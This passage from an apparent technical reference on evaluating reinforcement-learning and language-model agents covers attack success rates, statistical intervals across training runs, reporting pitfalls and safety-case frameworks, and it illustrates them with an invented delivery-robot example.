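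The choice of denominator affects attack success rates here as much as it does for robots. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) divides successful attacks by all attempts. Hu and colleagues include only questions that Jev answered correctly in at least two of three unchanged calls. They count an attack as successful only if at least two of three attacked calls give wrong answers, which makes a chance success much less likely than the noise floor for single calls suggests.

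### Which indicators carry over

| Indicator for robots and games | Use with language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Failure rate | Carries over, for single runs and for repeated attempts |
| Tail severity | Carries over as a count of severe violations, or as CVaR if harm has a numerical cost |
| Performance in held-out conditions | Carries over, with new tasks, reworded requests and changed tools |
| Attack success rate | Carries over, with a stated denominator and a noise floor |
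| Drop in return under attack | Replace with the change in failure rate and in task completion |
| Largest permitted numerical change | Replace with limits on access, number of queries and change of meaning |

Held-out conditions are harder to guarantee for language-model agents than in a game with generated levels. An evaluator rarely knows what a model saw in training, and an agent with web access may find published answers. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variants of their tasks, which makes it less likely that an agent has seen a task before or can look up its answer.

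A numerical limit such as $\varepsilon$ has no good equivalent for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request while a complete rewording can preserve it. Hu and colleagues instead state which parts of the input the attacker may edit and require that the correct answer stay the same. Their review kept 5,586 of 7,802 attacked questions. For attacks that add almost-correct options, the review lowered the measured success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%, mostly because the added options were often correct too.

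Attack tests on language models also limit the number of queries an attacker may send to the model. On the same 465 combinations of question and method, the attacker's first proposal succeeded 13.1% of the time and a full search 43.2%. An attack success rate for a language model should therefore be reported with the query limit, just as one for a robot should be reported with $\varepsilon$.

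## Reporting results so that others can compare and check them

An evaluator needs to report test results in enough detail that others can check them or compare them with another agent's. Published reports often leave out the details needed to do this.

### Pitfalls in published studies

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) looked for 11 pitfalls in 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning with neural networks to cybersecurity. Two reviewers rated every paper separately, agreed on 81.5% of the ratings and settled the rest by discussion.

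| Pitfall | Papers where it is clear | Papers where it is partial |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 28 | 19 |
| Training settings missing | 21 | 24 |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| Agent sees only part of the state, and the method ignores this | 20 | 20 |
| Incomplete description of the task | 4 | 35 |
| No allowance for conditions that change over time | 23 | 13 |
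| Gains that may come from the environment's design, not the policy | 15 | 18 |
| No good reason given for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 17 | 6 |
| Assumptions that cannot hold in real use | 10 | 9 |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8 when partial cases are counted as full ones. Counting only the clear cases, the average is about 3.0, which is still high for papers that had appeared at leading venues or collected many citations.

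One of the review's controlled experiments shows how much a result can change with a small detail, such as whether the attacker or the defender acts first. McFadden and colleagues used MiniCAGE, a simulated network of 13 computers in which a trained agent defends a critical server. The simulator runs in discrete steps, so one side has to act before the other. They trained defenders under different orders and then tested them under each fixed order. The best possible score is zero.

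| Order in training | Score when the attacker acts first | Score when the defender acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 |

The defenders trained to move first scored −17.2 when they did so and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The 95% intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference. A real attacker can act before the defender does, and a reader who saw only the −17.2 wouldn't know how much worse these defenders do in that case.

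The order of moves is also easy to get wrong in a report. The review by McFadden and colleagues describes defender-first as the original order. But Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, who also worked on that review, describe attacker-first as the standard order in CAGE 2, the challenge that MiniCAGE reproduces, in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026).

The evidence from another of the review's experiments is weaker. Over 20 training runs, an agent that looks for security flaws in websites found 75.2% of them with its original inputs (95% interval 59.4% to 90.9%) and 85.3% after the researchers corrected those inputs (76.7% to 94.0%). These intervals imply an approximate interval of −8 to 28 percentage points for the difference. McFadden and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the experiment can't rule out that the correction did nothing.

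### Training runs, attackers, contexts and episodes

Suppose a developer trains the delivery robot five times with different random seeds. An evaluator tests each of the five policies for 200 episodes on the home campus, 200 on unseen campuses and 200 under attack. For the attack test, the evaluator trains 100 attackers against each policy and uses the strongest. A failure is a collision with a person. The invented results are:

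| Training run | Failures, ordinary conditions | Failures, unseen campuses | Failures, strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 21 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 58 |
| 3 | 8 | 19 | 104 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 35 |
| Total of 1,000 episodes | 12 (1.2%) | 41 (4.1%) | 230 (23.0%) |

These counts vary for several reasons. Two trips by the same policy on the same campus can end differently by chance, and some campuses are harder than others. Training an attacker is partly random, so another search might find a stronger or weaker one. The five policies also differ from one another, although the same method produced them all.

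For an average over $m$ training runs, with $K$ contexts per run and $N$ episodes per context, *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{context}}}{mK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{mKN}.$$

Running more episodes reduces only the last term of the formula. The formula assumes that each policy gets its own contexts. If all five policies drive on the same 20 campuses, the differences in difficulty between campuses average out over 20 campuses, not 100. If the evaluator averages over attackers, they can form another level. If only the strongest attacker counts, the evaluator can repeat the whole search with new seeds to see how much the result depends on luck.

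The formula also shows that 1,000 episodes from one training run give only an imprecise estimate of a training method's mean failure rate. Suppose the failure rates of a method's policies have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Testing one policy for 1,000 episodes estimates the mean with a standard error of about 4.1 points, and testing it for a million episodes would only reduce this to 4.0. Testing five policies for 200 episodes each also takes 1,000 episodes, but the standard error is 1.9 points.

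*WATERFALL* (2026), which presents a method for designing reward functions automatically, points out that testing a single policy over a thousand episodes keeps the standard error of any success rate to at most 1.6 percentage points. That is enough for an operator who will install exactly that policy, but an operator who plans to retrain the robot every month needs to know how well the training method performs across runs.

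### Why the pooled interval is too narrow

The chance of failure differed between policies. Their failure counts range from 12 to 104, whereas nearly all would lie between 34 and 58 if every policy had a 23% chance of failing in each episode. Treating the 230 failures as the result of 1,000 independent trials gives a 95% binomial interval of 20.4% to 25.7%, but this calculation wrongly assumes that all the episodes have the same chance of failure.

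A bootstrap over runs does not require that assumption. The evaluator randomly draws five runs from the original five with replacement, so a run may appear more than once or not at all, and computes the mean failure rate of the draw. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. A simpler alternative is the $t$ interval, which is the mean plus or minus $2.78\,s/\sqrt{5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five failure rates.

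| Condition | Failure rate | Pooled binomial interval | Bootstrap over runs | $t$ interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.1% | 0.3% to 2.6% | 0% to 3.2% |
| Unseen campuses | 4.1% | 3.0% to 5.5% | 2.0% to 6.9% | 0.1% to 8.1% |
| Strongest attacker | 23.0% | 20.4% to 25.7% | 10.1% to 38.2% | 0.2% to 45.8% |

For the 1,000 attacked episodes, the bootstrap interval is more than five times as wide as the pooled one. Judging by the spread between runs, these episodes give about as much information about the training method as 26 independent episodes would.

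Neither of the wider intervals is fully reliable with so few runs. The $t$ interval assumes a normal distribution, but these skewed rates don't look normal. The bootstrap can only resample the five policies that training happened to produce.

The bootstrap's problem is worse with three runs. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which trains language-model agents, draws three seeds with replacement and then resamples test items within each. One of the 27 equally likely draws of seeds (3.7%) picks the worst run three times. Since 3.7% is more than 2.5%, a 95% interval that resamples only the runs ends exactly at the worst run observed. But the range of three runs misses the method's true median 25% of the time. The paper describes the coverage of its intervals as only approximate, and gives more weight to its method winning all nine comparisons of seed and environment.

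McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of runs affects the 95% interval by training every method 20 times on eight tasks in *CRAX*, a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning. The interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, after which it narrowed slowly. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues used ten runs for most of their experiments.

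### Summaries over runs and tasks

Researchers who compare training methods usually run each method several times on several tasks. The standard advice for such comparisons comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported.

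The usual summary was the median score over games, which was very unstable. Even with 100 runs each, two experiments with the same algorithm could produce medians that differed by 20%. With the mean, one game with an enormous score can dominate the result.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. For $n$ scores in ascending order, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes it as

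$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(j)}, \qquad k = \lfloor n/4 \rfloor.$$

With nine runs, the interquartile mean drops the two best and the two worst and averages the other five. Agarwal and colleagues first rescale each game's scores so that a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1, then pool the scores from all games before trimming. They compute the confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each game separately and keeps the set of games fixed. This worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

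The interquartile mean suits a comparison of typical performance, but it is a bad choice for safety because it discards the worst runs by design. For the delivery robot under attack, it drops run 4 and run 3, in which 52% of episodes ended in a collision, and gives a collision rate of 19% instead of 23%. A safety report should give the mean and the worst run.

A performance profile keeps all the runs. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, it plots the share of scores $x_{m,n}$ above every possible threshold $\tau$:

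$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

A higher curve is better for returns. The same plot works for failure rates, where a lower curve is better. Under attack, four of the robot's five policies have a collision rate above 10%, two are above 20% and one is above 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimate the probability of improvement, the chance that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, the method UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, although a paper had claimed that it was better.

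### Reliability across time, runs and episodes

Chan and colleagues measure the spread and tail risk of a fixed policy, and the same measures also work over the course of training and across training runs. They measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Where results vary | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within a training run | Interquartile range within short windows, after removing the trend | CVaR of drops between successive evaluations, and of drops from the best level so far |
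| Across training runs | Interquartile range across runs | CVaR of final performance across runs |
| Across episodes of a fixed policy | Interquartile range across episodes | CVaR across episodes |

Only the last row matters for a frozen policy. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

Bates and colleagues used several of these metrics to evaluate agents that defend computer networks, and their study is a good model in other ways. They trained every configuration 25 times and tested each final policy for 1,000 episodes. They were comparing different reward functions, so the returns were not comparable. Instead, they counted compromised computers, including those that the defender restored before the end of the same step.

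One of their adaptations compares the spread across runs by subtracting the mean from each run's return, dividing by the standard deviation and taking the interquartile range. However, if the mean and standard deviation come from those same runs, the division removes the spread being measured. A method whose runs differ by 100 points could then get the same figure as one whose runs differ by one point.

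### Newer advice on nested data and many comparisons

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, extend the 2021 advice to agents that operate phone apps. Their benchmark has 15 apps, with many tasks per app, many starting configurations per task and repeated attempts at each. They simulated such data to measure how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true score. Intervals computed by resampling only the attempts contained it 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations too raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks as well raised it to 95%. They did not resample the apps because they had chosen those deliberately.

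The models in this study were fixed, so there was no level for training runs. For the delivery robot on unseen campuses, the evaluator should resample both runs and campuses. The intervals in the table above resample only runs, so they apply only to the 20 campuses in the test.

D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for single success rates. Its coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below that for particular failure rates, so the Clopper–Pearson interval is safer when deciding whether to approve an agent.

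Chan and colleagues provide a significance test for comparing algorithms, with a correction for multiple comparisons, but Agarwal and colleagues advise against such tests. Readers tend to take "not significant" as proof that two methods are equal, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to report the size of the difference with an interval.

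Multiple comparisons are still a problem when results are reported with intervals. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero. Bista recommends a correction in this case. The simplest is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, which means using 99.75% intervals for 20 comparisons.

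### A reporting record

The record below lists what a reader needs, in the order in which the evaluator makes the decisions. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Policy and selection rule | Five policies from one training method, with seeds 1 to 5. Proposed for use: run 5, whose return in separate validation episodes was the median of the five. The policy samples its actions, as it will in use. |
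| Environment version | Campus simulator 3.2, with code and settings published. In each step, pedestrians move before the robot acts. |
| Test oracle | Any contact between the robot and a person, according to the simulator's true state. Unavoidable collisions count. |
| Contexts | Ordinary: home campus, random times of day. Unseen: 20 campuses not used for training or tuning, ten episodes on each, the same for every policy. |
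| Threat model and budget | The attacker wants a collision, can run a copy of the policy but cannot read its weights, and can change every camera pixel by up to 3% of its range at every step. |
| Attacker search | 100 learned attackers per policy, from a published list of settings and seeds. The evaluator picked the strongest on 50 episodes and tested it on 200 new ones. |
| Run and episode counts | 5 training runs × 3 conditions × 200 episodes = 3,000 episodes, plus those used to pick attackers. |
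| Indicators for the method, with 95% bootstrap intervals over runs | Collision rate: ordinary 1.2% (0.3% to 2.6%), unseen 4.1% (2.0% to 6.9%), attacked 23.0% (10.1% to 38.2%). Worst run: 4%, 9.5% and 52%. |
| Indicators for run 5, with 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals | Collision rate: ordinary 0.5% (0.01% to 2.8%), unseen 4.5% (2.1% to 8.4%), attacked 17.5% (12.5% to 23.5%). Parcels delivered: 96%, 88% and 70%. |
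| Excluded tests | Seven episodes in which the simulator crashed. The evaluator reran them with new seeds and lists the old ones. |
| Raw data | One row per episode: training run, condition, campus, attacker, seed, length, return, cost, collision and delivery. |

The selection rule comes first because it can change every result reported after it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the algorithm CURL had seemed better than DER, an older algorithm, partly because CURL's designers had used a more generous protocol, similar to reporting the best score reached instead of the final one. Under the same protocol, DER scored far higher than CURL's published results.

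Choosing the median run, as *WATERFALL* does for the recordings it shows to an AI judge, gives a typical example of the method. A developer may prefer to deploy the best run, which is reasonable if they report this and did not use the test episodes to choose it. Choosing the run with the fewest ordinary failures would have selected run 2, which never hit anyone on its home campus but hit someone in 29% of episodes under attack.

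The entry for contexts should also specify whether the starting state changes between episodes. D'Oro and colleagues wrote a small program that replays a recorded series of clicks without looking at the screen. On the benchmark OSWorld, where each task always starts from the same state, the program succeeded on 71.1% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model whose clicks it replayed. On their own benchmark, which varies the starting state, the program's success rate was 6.9% and the model's was 45.7%.

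Evaluators often don't report which tests they excluded, although exclusions can change a result as much as the choice of agent. D'Oro and colleagues report excluding 105 of the 201 tasks in the MobileWorld benchmark: 40 needed outside services they couldn't access, 57 relied on unstable servers, and eight failed every time because of a broken app. Readers can then judge whether the remaining 96 tasks are still representative.

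Raw data lets readers redo any analysis that the evaluator got wrong. With one row per episode, anyone could replace the pooled interval with a bootstrap, apply a stricter collision rule to the recorded costs, or count how many of the 41 failures on unseen campuses happened on a single campus. Agarwal and colleagues could re-examine several earlier comparisons only because other researchers had shared the results of individual runs.

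### From indicators to an acceptance decision

Suppose that, before testing, the operator had set the limits used at the start of this reference: a collision rate of at most 0.5% in ordinary use and at most 1% under attack. The policy fails because it exceeds the second limit. In the attack test, even the lower end of the interval for run 5 is 12.5%.

The ordinary test produced one collision in 200 episodes. The estimated rate of 0.5% just meets the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 2.8%. The evaluator should therefore record the result as undecided and run more episodes, choosing the number in advance.

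In safety engineering, such results become part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, present AMLAS-RL, a process for building one. It has six stages:

1. Set the system's safety requirements.
2. Translate them into requirements for the agent.
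3. Plan the training, the developers' own tests and the independent verification.
4. Train the agent and test it internally.
5. Have a separate team verify it.
6. Test it within the complete system.

The developers never see the verification plan, so they can't tune the agent to it. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

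| Measure | Internal test, 1,000 trials | Verification, 500 random trials | Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Mean time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passes both random tests but fails the targeted one, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the planning stage. The problem did not show up in the average over random starting positions, so it was worth deliberately testing difficult ones.

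The evidence for that decision is weaker than the pass and fail verdicts suggest. With 1,000 trials, a vehicle whose true success rate is 59% would score 60.2% or more in over a fifth of tests. The 57.6% has an interval of roughly 51% to 64%, so it doesn't prove a failure either. The time in unsafe zones is better evidence of failure, because a mean of 23.5 steps is possible only if some missions exceed the limit of 20. However, the mean of 15.9 in the internal test doesn't show that every mission stayed within that limit.

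The published record also contains two errors. A collision rate of 7.56% is impossible with exactly 1,000 trials, since it would mean 75.6 collisions. The verification team's formal properties swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the team checked the properties it intended, but readers can notice such errors only when the test counts and the oracle are public.

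*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework of questions with three overall goals, which are readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. These goals break down into ten subgoals and 17 questions, each of which needs supporting evidence. Ten questions concern safety, seven robustness, six generalisation and four transparency, with some counted under more than one topic.

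The framework covers matters that a failure rate can't measure, such as whether a person can take over and whether the logs would allow an investigation after an accident. But it doesn't set numerical limits, and the answers to its questions can be weak. When Dearstyne and colleagues asked whether a drone system could detect unfamiliar or hostile situations, one expert had no complete answer and assumed that some form of detection would already be on board. The published table still has a tick beside this answer. An evaluator could use the questions to find gaps in the evidence, then require a measured result where possible, such as the detector's miss rate.

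A good result on one indicator also doesn't justify skipping the others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised a Stanford team's tests of more than 500 image-recognition models on five measures of reliability, including accuracy on slightly different data, detection of unfamiliar data and resistance to attack. Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on other data, which improved several. CSET warns that anything not measured, including performance in real use, may not improve either.

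Image classifiers don't act in an environment, so the finding may not carry over fully to trained agents. But if the developer retrains the delivery robot against its strongest attackers, the finding is still a good reason to repeat the tests on the home and unseen campuses as well as the attack test.
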